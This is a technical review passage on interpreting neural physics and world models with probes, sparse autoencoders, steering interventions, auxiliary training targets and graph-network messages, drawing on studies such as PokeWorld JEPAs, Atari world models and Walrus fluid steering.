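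The sparse autoencoder's settings also affect the results. Cyclone scores were best with 2,048 or 4,096 features, and MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that larger dictionaries split cyclones into several regional features. In the equation-trained networks, however, larger dictionaries gave higher correlations, perhaps partly because there were more candidates to choose from. Those networks also used 77–141 active features to describe 128 numbers, so the features hardly simplified the description.

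Which moment a feature matches can depend on the layer, as with the six-hour shift in GraphCast. The layer may also affect the size of the patterns, since Beylich and colleagues found that all three of their weather models refine forecasts from coarse to fine scales. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald examined only one of Walrus's 40 blocks, so the others could contain clearer features.

Finally, a striking example can make a feature look more reliable than it is. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) replaces the encoder's fixed threshold with a learned curve for each feature and applies this method to a small weather model called SONNY. One feature was concentrated over western Europe and peaked on 27 June 2019, during a record heatwave. Adding its direction to the hidden state raised the forecast temperature in Europe by an average of 1.4 °C. But Cheon tested this on only five days of that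 heatwave and did not try other directions for comparison. With 975 active features and extreme weather somewhere on most days, some features will peak during a memorable event by chance. Testing the feature on many heatwaves, and counting the days when it was active without one, would show whether it responds to heatwaves in general.

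## Testing whether the model uses the variable

A probe can read a quantity from a hidden state even if the later layers, which produce the output, do not respond to the direction the probe reads. Testing whether the model uses the quantity requires an intervention, which means changing the hidden state and measuring the effect on the output.

### A readable number that does nothing

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The second, h₂, is an object's speed in m/s, and the first, h₁, is the same speed plus a little noise. The decoder predicts the distance travelled in the next second as

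distance = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂.

A probe for speed puts all its weight on h₂, because h₂ matches speed exactly, and gets an R² of 1. But raising h₂ by 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, while raising h₁ by 1 adds a metre to it. The model uses speed, but not along the probe's direction. If changing the hidden state along a probe's direction has no effect, that is evidence that the model doesn't use that direction, but it may still use the quantity.

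If the next layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, any change d with Wd = 0 has no effect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to changes that leave the output of all the remaining layers the same. A probe can still read from such directions, because fitting it doesn't involve the later layers. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, removing the probes' directions from a network that solves sudokus and mazes changed its behaviour about as little as removing random ones. Conversely, in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), adding a vector to a language model's hidden state can make it perform a task even when applying the model's output layer directly to that state does not reveal the answer.

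### The procedure

1. Choose a direction, such as a probe's weights, a principal component or the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of runs.
2. Move the hidden state along it by measured amounts, for example from −2 to +2 standard deviations of its natural variation in that direction.
3. Decode each altered state, and measure both the intended quantity and those that should stay the same.
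4. Feed the altered output back into the encoder, and check that the hidden state has moved by about the intended amount.
5. Check that the output is still realistic, in the worst cases as well as the typical ones.
6. Repeat the test with random directions, and with a push that should work if the method does.

The test should include random directions for comparison, because pushing the hidden state in almost any direction changes the output a little. In Modgil's exploratory work, a slow direction in the pixel predictor's hidden state had a correlation of 0.83 with enstrophy. Moving the hidden state two standard deviations along this direction changed the enstrophy of the output by only 1–5%. In two of the three trained copies, that change was within the range that random directions produced.

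A positive control, meaning an intervention that should change the model's output, guards against mistaking a failed intervention for evidence that the model doesn't use the variable. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a steering experiment on a language model that included one. The control changed none of 400 answers, so the study drew no conclusion from its other steering results.

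The procedure also needs an output to measure. Alam steered a video encoder that produces no frames and so could measure the effect only from later predictions about the clip, much as in the many-direction edits of V-JEPA 2.

### 84 directions that barely move a flow

Modgil's third study applies most of this procedure to fluids. It describes each decoded flow with two numbers, the amplitude a = log E and the shape s = log(Z/E), where E is energy and Z enstrophy. Doubling every velocity quadruples both E and Z, so a rises by 1.39 and s stays the same. Shifting energy from large eddies to small ones raises s. The selectivity of a direction for shape is

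|Δs| / (|Δa| + |Δs|),

which is 0 for a pure amplitude control and 1 for a pure shape control. In its final form, the test requires all of the following:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Size | a and s together change by at least 0.2 per standard deviation of push |
| Consistency | The output rises or falls steadily with the push (rank correlation of at least 0.9) |
| Selectivity | At least 0.7 for a shape control, at most 0.2 for an amplitude control |
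| Re-encoding | The recovered move correlates with the intended one at 0.9 or more, and is 0.5 to 2 times as large |
| Dependence on the frame | At most half of the change is a single pattern added to every frame |
| Realism | The energy spectrum stays close to the natural range, and at most 1% of frames have grid artefacts |

Modgil first tested 21 networks from the earlier experiments, using the first four principal components of each. The largest effect was 0.086, or about 9% per standard deviation, so none of the 84 directions met even the weaker size threshold of 0.1 used at the time. The first section described a direction that tracked shape but barely changed the output. That direction had been fitted with labels, and its correlation with shape was 0.97–0.99. An untrained encoder reached 0.96, so the high correlation was not evidence of learning either.

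The networks may still have had a usable direction for shape. The directions tested came from features averaged over the whole 8 × 8 map, and shifting every cell equally leaves the differences between cells unchanged. If the decoder draws eddies mainly from those differences, such a shift will have little effect, but one that varies across the map might work, much as a learned edit did in the two-disc model.

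### Building a control that the decoder needs

Modgil then redesigned the network so that the decoder would have to get amplitude and shape from a code of eight numbers. One encoder computes this code from the original flow. The code sets gains and offsets at every stage of the decoder, which builds the picture from coarse to fine. A second encoder supplies the content, such as where the eddies are, but it receives the flow scaled to a fixed strength, so the decoder can get the original strength only from the code.

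At first this gave control over the output's amplitude but not its shape. A probe could read shape from the code with an R² of 0.95, but changing the code did not change the output's shape. This resembles the two-number example, because the decoder could still get shape from the content encoder and did not need the copy in the code.

To solve this, Modgil made the content encoder's copy less reliable by randomly distorting the balance between large and small eddies in that encoder's input at each training step. The code's encoder still received the original input. The table shows the effect of stronger distortion in exploratory runs. The first row comes from an earlier version of the decoder.

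| Strength of distortion | R² for shape, content encoder's input | Selectivity of the shape direction | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.039 |

A shape control appeared even when the content encoder's input still contained much of the shape information. Presumably the code only needs to be the more reliable source of that information.

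The decoder also needed changing because its method of enlarging the picture produced checkerboard patterns under strong pushes, in up to 14% of frames in one early version. Tests based on medians missed the problem because the typical frame looked fine. The patterns disappeared in exploratory runs with a decoder that enlarges the picture by copying neighbouring values, then smooths it with learned filters.

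Modgil next had to find the two controls within the code without labels. Principal components did not work well because amplitude and shape are correlated in the data (−0.82), and the components mix them. For amplitude, Modgil looked for the direction whose effect on the output is closest to multiplying the whole field by a constant. For shape, Modgil considered only directions in which a small push leaves the output's amplitude unchanged, and picked the one along which the code varies most. A simpler rule, which only required the shape direction to be at right angles to the amplitude direction within the code, found directions that changed amplitude and shape about equally, because directions at right angles in the code can still have overlapping effects on the output.

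For the final test, Modgil trained fresh networks and used two new test sets:

| Network | Usable amplitude control | Usable shape control |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned network | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| The same without distortion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Untrained | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The preset criterion required both controls to work in at least four of the five redesigned networks. Two shape directions failed, so the study's claim counts as partially supported. One was weak, changed amplitude more than shape, and produced artefacts in up to 4.7% of frames. The other changed almost nothing but shape, but it made the energy spectrum slightly too unusual on one test set.

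Some of the uncertainty comes from the search for a shape control rather than from the networks. A second rule, which took the second principal component of the code, also found a valid shape control in three of the five networks, including the two where the main rule had failed. Every redesigned network therefore had a usable shape control, although this count gives each network two chances. With only five networks, the 95% confidence interval for the main rule's success rate runs from 15% to 95%.

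The design partly guarantees the amplitude result because it gives the decoder no other source of amplitude information. The experiment tested whether a rule could find the control without labels. The shape result is more informative because the decoder had another source of shape information, but someone still had to choose shape as the property to distort. The extra control raised the reconstruction error to about 2.2 times that of the regularized autoencoder.

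### Two learned Atari simulators

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, combines probes and interventions on two world models trained on the video games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame with a diffusion model. The true positions and scores come from the game console's memory. These are the R² values in Breakout for the best layer:

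| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In Pong, which has no bricks, both models scored at least 0.95 for the ball's position. The paddle and score results are not evidence of learning, because raw pixels do as well. The ball results are better evidence, but in IRIS most of the score comes from the frame compressor, which reaches 0.83 for horizontal position, while the transformer adds only 0.02.

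The baselines for the ball also look too weak. With shuffled labels, the probes scored about −0.5, but a well-regularized probe should score near zero. On a random network, they scored about −1.2 for every quantity, including the paddle position, which can be decoded almost perfectly from pixels. Both results suggest overfitting, so the gap between the trained models and the baselines is probably larger than the improvement due to training.

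Zhang then shifted the hidden states in the middle of the IRIS transformer along the probes' directions and measured the change in the predicted probabilities of the next tokens using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The size of the shift correlated with the KL divergence at about 0.97 for the ball and the paddle, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

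The correlation does not support this, because a random direction could give the same result. For small pushes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the push in any direction that has an effect. Over evenly spaced pushes starting from zero, the size of the push and its square have a correlation of about 0.97. The study doesn't report results for a random direction.

At the largest push, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and only 0.002 for the ball, which means that at most about 3% of the probability moved between tokens on average for the ball. By comparison, replacing the token for the part of the screen with the score and bricks gave a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted tokens. Pushing along the ball direction therefore has at most a small effect, and the study did not check whether the predicted ball moved, or moved the right way. Decoding the predicted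 tokens and locating the ball would show this. Zhang reports no interventions on DIAMOND.

### Interventions in physics-informed networks

Interventions can also target the weights. In *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026) try to link physical concepts to layers of physics-informed networks, the equation-trained networks from the previous section. Their tool takes as input a diagram of how the physical quantities depend on each other. It increases all the weights of one layer by a random percentage, typically about 10% or less, and measures how much each quantity changes in the output. It then assigns to each quantity the layer that affects it most.

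They tested one network trained on Burgers' equation,

u_t + u u_x = ν u_xx,

where u is velocity, ν is viscosity and the subscripts are derivatives in time and space. Over 100 random increases, the tool assigned viscosity to the same layer 69 times. But scaling that layer usually changed the output in the opposite direction from a rise in viscosity. The team takes this as a warning that a large response does not establish a physical link.

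A more basic reason to doubt the link is that the viscosity is fixed at 0.01/π, so nothing in the hidden state needs to vary with it, as with a network trained only on water. Scaling a whole layer also changes everything that passes through it, so this test can't isolate one variable.

The assignments depended on which part of the solution the team examined. On times from 0.5 to 0.8, within the training range of 0 to 1, only two of the seven quantities stayed assigned to the same layer. On times from 1 to 2, where the prediction error rose from 4% to 32%, only one did. Patkhedkar and colleagues suggest that the roles of layers shift with the conditions, but many of the original assignments were close to ties. The spatial gradient, for example, went to its original layer in only 23 of 100 trials and to its new one in 22, so small changes could have reversed the order.

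In a second test, on a damped oscillator, mass and damping had identical counts in every condition. This would happen if the tool assessed both using the same feature of the motion, in which case it could not distinguish them.

Patil and colleagues changed the last hidden state directly, which avoids the problem of scaling a whole layer. They also checked that removing more of a feature has a proportionally larger effect, but this is true of any feature when the output layer is linear.

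### When a push works for the wrong reason

A push can also change the output by putting the network in a state that no real input produces. Grant and colleagues give an example with a hidden state of four numbers. A unit in the next layer outputs h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ when this is positive, and zero otherwise. The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so the unit outputs zero for all of them.

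A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first B state to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the silent unit now outputs 0.5. The network classifies the result as A, but only because of this unit, which plays no part in recognizing real examples of A. The experiment relies on a route the network never normally uses, yet it would appear to confirm how the network works.

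Limiting the size of the change to a hidden state helps, but the result can still be far from the states the model normally produces. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Raising just one of them by 2 can leave both within their usual ranges, but it moves their difference by 14 standard deviations.

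Natural states can also lie on a curve, so moving a state in a straight line can take it off the curve even when both endpoints are natural. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, trained a world model on images of a car in a valley. As the car's position changed, the encoder's output traced a curve in a 64-dimensional space. When they moved the hidden state in a straight line between two positions, the decoded car blurred halfway and then jumped to its destination. When they moved it along the curve, the decoded car moved smoothly up the hill.

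These pictures are good evidence that the path matters. The team also calculated a probability for each position, and these probabilities shifted more smoothly along the curve. That smoothness is partly due to the method, which calculates the probabilities from the distance between the hidden state and the same averages that define the curve.

*Physics Steering* (2025), the best-known success in fluids, raises similar questions. Fear, McCabe and colleagues averaged the hidden states of Walrus, the large fluid model from the previous section, over shear flows with vortices and again over smooth ones. They subtracted the smooth average from the vortex average to get a "vortex" direction. Subtracting this direction from the hidden states during a forecast removed vortices, and adding it created them in a flow that would have stayed smooth. Creating vortices is the harder test because Walrus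 predicts changes from one step to the next, so an edit that suppressed all change would also keep a flow smooth. Directions for diffusion and simulation speed worked similarly.

In these experiments, the direction had a different value at each location, so it could contain an average picture of a vortex, which the push would copy into the flow. Subtracting the direction also inverted the pressure pattern in one test, although weaker vortices should have flattened it. A direction averaged over all locations produced a smaller, less well-formed vortex, even with a stronger push, but the other fields looked more natural. The averaged direction also added rotation to simulations of colliding gases, mostly along shock fronts, where vortices would be expected.

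Fear and colleagues judged the results mainly by eye and report no comparison with random directions. They also found that flows further from forming vortices on their own needed a stronger push, and eventually the push completely distorted the velocity and pressure fields. The experiments show that pushing along these directions changes Walrus's output, but they don't establish whether the altered flows obey the equations of motion. The fields could also look natural because later processing repairs a disturbed state, as could also be true of the strengthened hurricane in GraphCast.

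Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the altered states are from natural ones. They also recommend repeating the intervention in different contexts, since a change that seems harmless in one context can alter the output in another. They further suggest projecting the altered state back onto the range of natural states. In their four-number example, this deactivates the extra unit, and the class no longer changes.

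For a simulated system, one can also compare the altered output with the correct answer. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, defines steerability as how closely a push reproduces the effect of actually changing the input. To test a viscosity direction, one would run the solver twice from the same starting flow, once at the original viscosity and once at a higher one. The forecast with the push should match the second run in every field, not just lose energy faster.

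## Training targets that make a variable readable

Modgil made a shape control appear by changing the training data. Changing what a network has to predict can also let a probe read a variable it could not find before. The most controlled evidence comes from *What Can Latent World Models Know?* by Tan, Xu and colleagues, which is also the source of the recovery references for mass, drag and stiffness discussed earlier.

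### Six models of a pushed object

PokeWorld is a simulated flat arena in which a robot finger pushes an object. All objects look the same, but mass, drag and contact stiffness vary from episode to episode. Stiffness, k, determines how hard the object pushes back when the finger presses into it. If the two overlap by a distance d, the contact force is kd^(3/2). A camera records one greyscale frame per time step. Other sensors record the finger's position, velocity and touch, including the peak force within each step.

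Tan and colleagues trained six JEPAs on the same 4,000 episodes with the same architecture. An encoder turns each step into a hidden state, and a transformer combines these hidden states with the finger's commands into a summary of the history. From this summary, the model predicts the hidden states 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. The models differ in whether they receive the finger sensors and whether they also have to predict the sensors' future readings. The table gives the R² of linear probes on the summary, for 16-step stretches with contact:

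| Receives, besides video | Predicts, besides hidden states | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Finger motion, touch | Nothing | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Nothing | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Nothing | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Nothing | Finger motion, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
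| Recovery reference, all sensors | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

When a model receives touch as input but is not trained to predict it, stiffness can be read from the model only at chance level, although a supervised estimator reaches 0.78 from the same sensors. A model trained to predict touch from video alone reaches 0.43.

That 0.43 is far above the recovery reference of −0.03 for video and commands. The estimator behind this reference received only the object's path, extracted from the frames, while the world model received the whole frames, including the finger, and was also trained with touch readings. The low reference therefore reflects the estimator, not a lack of information in the video.

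For mass and drag, all six models fall well short of the full-sensor references. Small neural-network probes did no better, but this is weak evidence that the information is missing, because the probes probably fitted poorly. They scored 0.00 for mass on the first two models in the table, where linear probes scored 0.13 and 0.21.

### Why predicting touch reveals stiffness

A model trained on squared error minimizes its loss by predicting the average outcome given its inputs. Representing a parameter therefore lowers the loss only if the parameter changes that average for at least one target.

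Stiffness hardly changes how the object moves. Suppose the finger strikes a free object, with no damping and no force driving the finger. By conservation of energy, the peak force is proportional to k^(2/5), where k is the stiffness. The stiffest objects in PokeWorld are 12 times as stiff as the softest, so their peak force is about 2.7 times as high. But the contact is shorter and the total impulse is the same, so the object leaves at the same speed. Encoding stiffness therefore helps a model a lot if it predicts peak force, but only a little if it predicts only later frames.

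Tan and colleagues tested this by varying the weight of contact frames in the touch loss, keeping the rest of the model the same. As they lowered it from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the R² for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00. Each value comes from a single training run, but the trend is clear.

JEPAs are especially likely to drop such a variable because the encoder produces the targets as well as the inputs. If the encoder leaves touch out of the hidden state, the predictor never has to predict touch. A sensor reading used as a target comes from outside the network, so training cannot simplify the task this way.

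The regularizer that keeps hidden states close to a Gaussian also affects how readable stiffness is. In the model that receives and predicts everything, lowering the regularizer's weight from 0.3 to 0.005 raised the R² for stiffness from 0.13 to 0.57.

### Predicting further ahead

The prediction horizon affects which variables are readable, as the length of the input did for the orbit transformers. Tan and colleagues compared video-only models with different prediction heads, the small output networks that make the forecasts:

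| Prediction heads | Position, strong regularizer | Velocity, strong regularizer | Position, weak regularizer | Velocity, weak regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, for the next step | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Three, all for the next step | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Three, for 1, 4 and 16 steps | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The middle row is a control in which prediction has the same total weight in the loss as in the last row. With the strong regularizer, this control raises the score for position from 0.05 to 0.34, though results vary widely between runs. Part of the rise to 0.90 therefore comes from giving prediction more weight relative to the regularizer. For velocity with the weak regularizer, most of the gain comes from the longer horizon.

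Velocity matters more at a longer horizon because its effect on position accumulates. An object that starts at 0.5 units per second, with a drag of 1 per second, travels 0.024 units in one step of 0.05 s and 0.275 units in sixteen steps. Ignoring its velocity causes an error 11 times as large at sixteen steps as at one, and a squared error about 130 times as large.

Developers can also supply velocity directly. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave two world models a single frame of context, the velocity error was about 130%. Adding the true velocity at the start of the forecast reduced the error to 1–2% but did not consistently increase task reward.

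Training a model to predict further ahead does not make every variable easier to read with a linear probe. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained a JEPA for simulated robots to predict the next hidden state from camera images and actions. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) changed the predictor to forecast one to five steps ahead directly from the current hidden state. Both papers probed their models on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. The linear probe's correlation with the block's angle was 0.90 in the original model and 0.83 in the new one, while a neural-network probe's rose slightly, from 0.990 to 0.995.

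The lower linear score may reflect how the hidden state encodes the angle. If all angles θ are equally common and a hidden state stores sin θ and cos θ exactly, the best linear probe for θ has a correlation of only 0.78, because θ jumps by 2π once per turn. Probing for the sine and cosine instead would avoid this problem.

### The slope ratio

These scores do not show whether the forecasts depend on the variable. To measure this, Tan and colleagues separately regress the model's forecasts and the true outcomes on the parameter, controlling for the starting state and the other parameters. The slope ratio is the parameter's slope for the forecasts divided by its slope for the true outcomes.

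Suppose that raising drag from 1 to 3 per second shortens a glide from 28 to 15 cm, a slope of −6.5 cm per unit of drag. If a model's forecasts fall from 20 to 7 cm, they have the same slope, so the ratio of the forecast slope to the true slope is 1. If the model forecasts 21 cm in both cases, the ratio is 0. If its forecasts rise from 20 to 23 cm, the slope is +1.5 and the ratio is −0.23, negative because the forecasts change in the wrong direction.

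In the first case, every forecast is 8 cm too short. A forecast with a ratio of 1 therefore depends on the parameter as the physics does, but it can still be inaccurate.

### When readout and forecasts disagree

The model that receives and predicts all the sensors gives a weak readout of drag, with an R² of 0.13 on glides from the standard test set. The R² was higher on a separate set of glides with evenly spread drag values, but still well below the reference of 0.99. Yet the model's 16-step forecasts on this second set had a slope ratio of 1.04, although they were generally too short.

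The model's design may explain this. Its 16-step prediction is a linear function of the summary, plus a term for the commands, so the summary must contain the object's predicted position in linear form. That position depends on both speed and drag. To extract drag, a probe would have to divide the predicted distance by the current speed, which a linear probe cannot do.

The ratio of 1.04 also does not show that the model keeps an estimate of drag for later use. When a forecast starts during a glide, the input already shows the object slowing down, so the model only has to continue the trend. In another test, the forecast began while the finger was still pushing the object, and the finger then withdrew. The model would have needed to infer drag from earlier motion to forecast this glide, and its slope ratio was −0.03.

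The opposite mismatch appeared in a model Tan and colleagues trained to make the parameters readable. It also received the object's position and velocity, and had to predict quantities that are linear in the parameters or their logarithms. For drag, the target was the change in log speed over four steps of a glide, which equals −0.2γ, where γ is the drag coefficient. A probe on this model read drag with an R² of 0.82 on the standard glides and almost perfectly on the separate set. But the model forecast longer glides at higher drag, although higher drag actually shortens them. The drag target has its own output head, so the network can predict it well without using it correctly in the position forecast.

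### What limits the response to a push

The same extra targets raised the readout of mass before a push from 0.10 to 0.48. The slope ratio for the push's predicted effect (the difference between displacement with and without the push) rose less, from 0.05 to 0.23. Even a model given the true parameters reached only 0.56. The ratio for stiffness was higher, 0.72 with the extra targets, probably because the models predict peak force directly.

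To find out whether the hidden state or the prediction head was at fault, Tan and colleagues froze the networks and trained new heads. Some heads learned to predict the future hidden state, and others the effect of the push. In the table, an error of 0 means the predicted effect is exact, and an error of 1 is equal to that of predicting no effect. Always predicting the average effect gives an error of 0.51.

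| New head | Error, without extra targets | Slope ratio for mass, without extra targets | Error, with extra targets | Slope ratio for mass, with extra targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the future hidden state | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Predicts the push's effect | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Predicts the push's effect, given the true parameters | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.15 | 1.16 |

Training the head on the push's effect nearly halves the error. A head trained on hidden states hardly improves even with the true parameters, and its error is still 0.31–0.33. The team concludes that the head's training objective limits the accuracy of the predicted effect more than the hidden state's content does.

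This holds for the overall error but not for the dependence on mass. Without the extra targets, the error falls just as far, to 0.19, but the slope ratio stays near zero, so the improvement cannot come from using mass. The predicted effect can depend substantially on mass only if the head has access to mass, either through a hidden state that makes it readable or as a direct input. Even the heads trained on hidden states reach slope ratios of 0.38 and 0.45 when given the true parameters, although their errors barely fall.

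These heads also need training data in which the same situation plays out with and without the push. A simulator can replay a situation exactly, but a real robot can only do so approximately.

### Force on real robots

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison of inputs and targets on RH20T, a collection of camera and force-sensor recordings from real robots. They trained on 2,947 episodes from one robot and tested on 12 tasks absent from the training data. The R² for the current force was 0.88 when the model received force and also predicted it, and −0.16 when the model received force but predicted only hidden states.

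An untrained network with the same inputs scored 0.91 on current force, so training the first model without a force target removed a signal that was readable at the start. The robot's position remained readable in that model, at 0.96.

For force 0.4 seconds later, the model that both received and predicted force scored 0.47, compared with 0.38 for the untrained network and 0.46 for a supervised estimator. The modest gain over the untrained network is better evidence that training helped.

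One result from PokeWorld did not carry over to the real gripper recordings. In the simulation, training a model to predict touch from video made stiffness readable, but a model trained to predict force from video alone on the real recordings scored −0.21 for the current force. Force on a real gripper may be much harder to infer from a small greyscale image. The recordings also have no labels for mass or friction, so this test covers force, which changes over time, rather than a hidden parameter.

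### Robot state as a target

Maes and colleagues also probed LeWorldModel on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The linear probe's correlation was 0.997 for the cube's position and 0.991 for the gripper's, but only 0.12 for the gripper's yaw (its rotation about the vertical axis) and 0.10 for joint velocity. The low velocity score is unsurprising because the encoder receives one frame at a time. But the frames do contain information about yaw, since a probe on DINOv2, an image network pretrained on about 124 million images, reached 0.83 for it.

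*Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents PSG-JEPA, which adds two small output heads to LeWorldModel for training only. One head predicts the robot's joint angles, gripper opening and gripper pose from each hidden state. The other uses the hidden states of two frames to predict how much the joint angles change between them.

In tests of the two models, the correlation for gripper yaw was at most 0.11 in LeWorldModel, while in PSG-JEPA it was 0.94 with a linear probe and 0.98 with a neural-network probe. Gripper velocity also became easier to read from two successive hidden states, with the linear probe's correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.69. Velocity was not a training target, but gripper opening was, and if a probe can read the opening from each of two hidden states, it can get the velocity by subtraction.

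The design of the extra head affects how much the encoder learns. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a similar method and recommends keeping the head as shallow as possible, because a deeper head can compute more of the target itself, leaving less for the encoder to learn.

PSG-JEPA also improved planning. A planner trained briefly on the frozen hidden states succeeded in 95.0% of trials, compared with 80.7% for LeWorldModel. But readable robot state does not explain most of this gain:

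| Version | Average correlation for robot state | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 0.94 | 95.0% |
| State head only | 0.93 | 81.3% |
| Joint-change head only | 0.69 | 93.3% |

With only the state head, the robot's state was almost as readable as with both heads, but planning was hardly better than in LeWorldModel. The joint-change head produced most of the planning gain but left the robot's state about as hard to read as before.

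### Does a supervised variable count as recovered?

Training a network to output gripper yaw in effect trains a probe for yaw. A later probe score of 0.98 shows that the images determine yaw and that the encoder can compute it. A recovery reference provides the same kind of evidence. The score does not show that learning to predict the future leads a network to represent yaw, and LeWorldModel's result suggests that such learning often does not.

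There is a stronger case that models recovered stiffness in PokeWorld. The models in the first table never received a stiffness label. They were trained to predict force readings, which a real robot could record, and stiffness became readable because it helped them predict those readings. Someone still had to choose touch as a target, and a developer who did not suspect that stiffness mattered might have left touch out.

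Supervising a model on a variable does not guarantee that its forecasts use that variable, which may matter more to a user than how the model came to encode it. When Tan and colleagues used the true mass, drag and stiffness as training targets, probe scores exceeded the recovery references. In the push test, the slope ratio for mass rose from about 0.07 to 0.31, but the error of the predicted effect also rose, from 0.85 to 0.97, which is hardly better than predicting no effect. The slope ratio for drag after a release was still zero.

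*JEPA-x* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on a set of robot manipulation tasks. Training LeWorldModel to output the positions and orientations of objects raised the R² for the handled object's position from 0.978 to 0.991, but the success rate barely changed, from 53.6% to 53.7%. The hidden states did not become easier to forecast either. A newly trained predictor's error, relative to the error from assuming that nothing changes, went from 0.36 to 0.37.

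Wen and colleagues' own method, JEPA-x, instead uses a second encoder to turn the simulator's physical state into a separate hidden state. Predictions from either encoder's history must match the future hidden states of both encoders. This left the R² for position at 0.978, but the forecast error fell to 0.10 and the success rate rose to 78.2%. When they paired each video with the physical states of a different episode, success fell to 3.6%, so the gain depends on the correct physical information and not just on the extra encoder.

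Position was already easy to read from the hidden state without supervision, so this experiment provides little evidence about variables that the original hidden state lacks, such as gripper yaw in LeWorldModel. A more direct test would add yaw as a training target and measure whether the model gets better at predicting contacts that depend on the gripper's orientation.

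## Architectures that give a variable its own place

Extra training targets can make a variable readable somewhere in the hidden state. A designer can also build the network so that one part has to represent the variable, and then inspect that part. Researchers have done this for the forces between bodies and the electric charges on atoms.

### Why messages become forces

A graph network for interacting bodies predicts each body's acceleration in three steps. For each pair of bodies, a message function takes the properties of both, such as position, mass and charge, and outputs a vector called a message. The network then adds up the messages that each body receives. Finally, an update function computes the body's acceleration from this sum and the body's own properties. Training compares only the predicted accelerations with the true ones, so the network learns the messages without labels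 for them.

Newtonian mechanics has the same layout: forces between pairs, a sum, and a division by mass. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, showed that this can force the messages to match the forces. Leave mass aside for now, and let U be the update function, m₁, m₂, … the messages a body receives and f₁, f₂, … the forces on it. If the predictions are perfect, then

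U(m₁ + m₂ + …) = f₁ + f₂ + ….

If this holds for any number of bodies, it also holds for a single sender, so U(m₁) = f₁, and likewise for the others. Substituting gives

U(m₁ + m₂ + …) = U(m₁) + U(m₂) + ….

A continuous function with this property is linear. If messages also have as many components as forces, and U is invertible, each message is a linear transformation of the force, m = Af.

For example, let A be the matrix [[2, 0], [1, 1]]. The force (3, −1) becomes the message (2 × 3, 3 − 1) = (6, 2), and a second force, (1, 2), becomes (2, 3). The messages add up to (8, 5). To undo A, the update function halves the first number and subtracts the result from the second, which gives the net force, (4, 1).

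Because the messages are added together, they cannot be a nonlinear function of the force. If each message were the cube of a one-dimensional force, forces of 3 and 1 would give messages of 27 and 1. The cube root of their sum, 28, is 3.04, but the net force is 4. The messages can still be any invertible linear mixture of the force's components.

The derivation leaves two other freedoms. A can differ between receiving bodies, because the update function also takes the receiving body's properties as input. If every body in the training data has exactly three neighbours, each message can also include a constant, because the update function can subtract three times that constant.

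### Limiting the number of components

Cranmer and colleagues tested this on simulated particles that interact through springs, electric charges or gravity-like forces. One version of the network had 100 message components, and another had as many as the force has (two or three). A third had 100 components and was trained with a sparsity penalty added to the loss, equal to 0.01 times the average total size of a message's components. A component that doesn't help prediction then only adds to the loss, so training pushes it towards zero.

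They took the two or three components that varied most and predicted each from the true force with a linear regression. These are the R² values:

| Message | Springs, 2D | Inverse-square attraction, 3D | Charges, 2D | Charges, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 components | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| As many components as the force | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 100 components, sparsity penalty | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

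This regression runs in the opposite direction from an ordinary probe, so it measures whether force is prominent, not whether it is decodable. If the unrestricted network predicts well for any number of bodies, the derivation implies that a linear probe on all 100 components should still recover the force. The team does not report such a probe.

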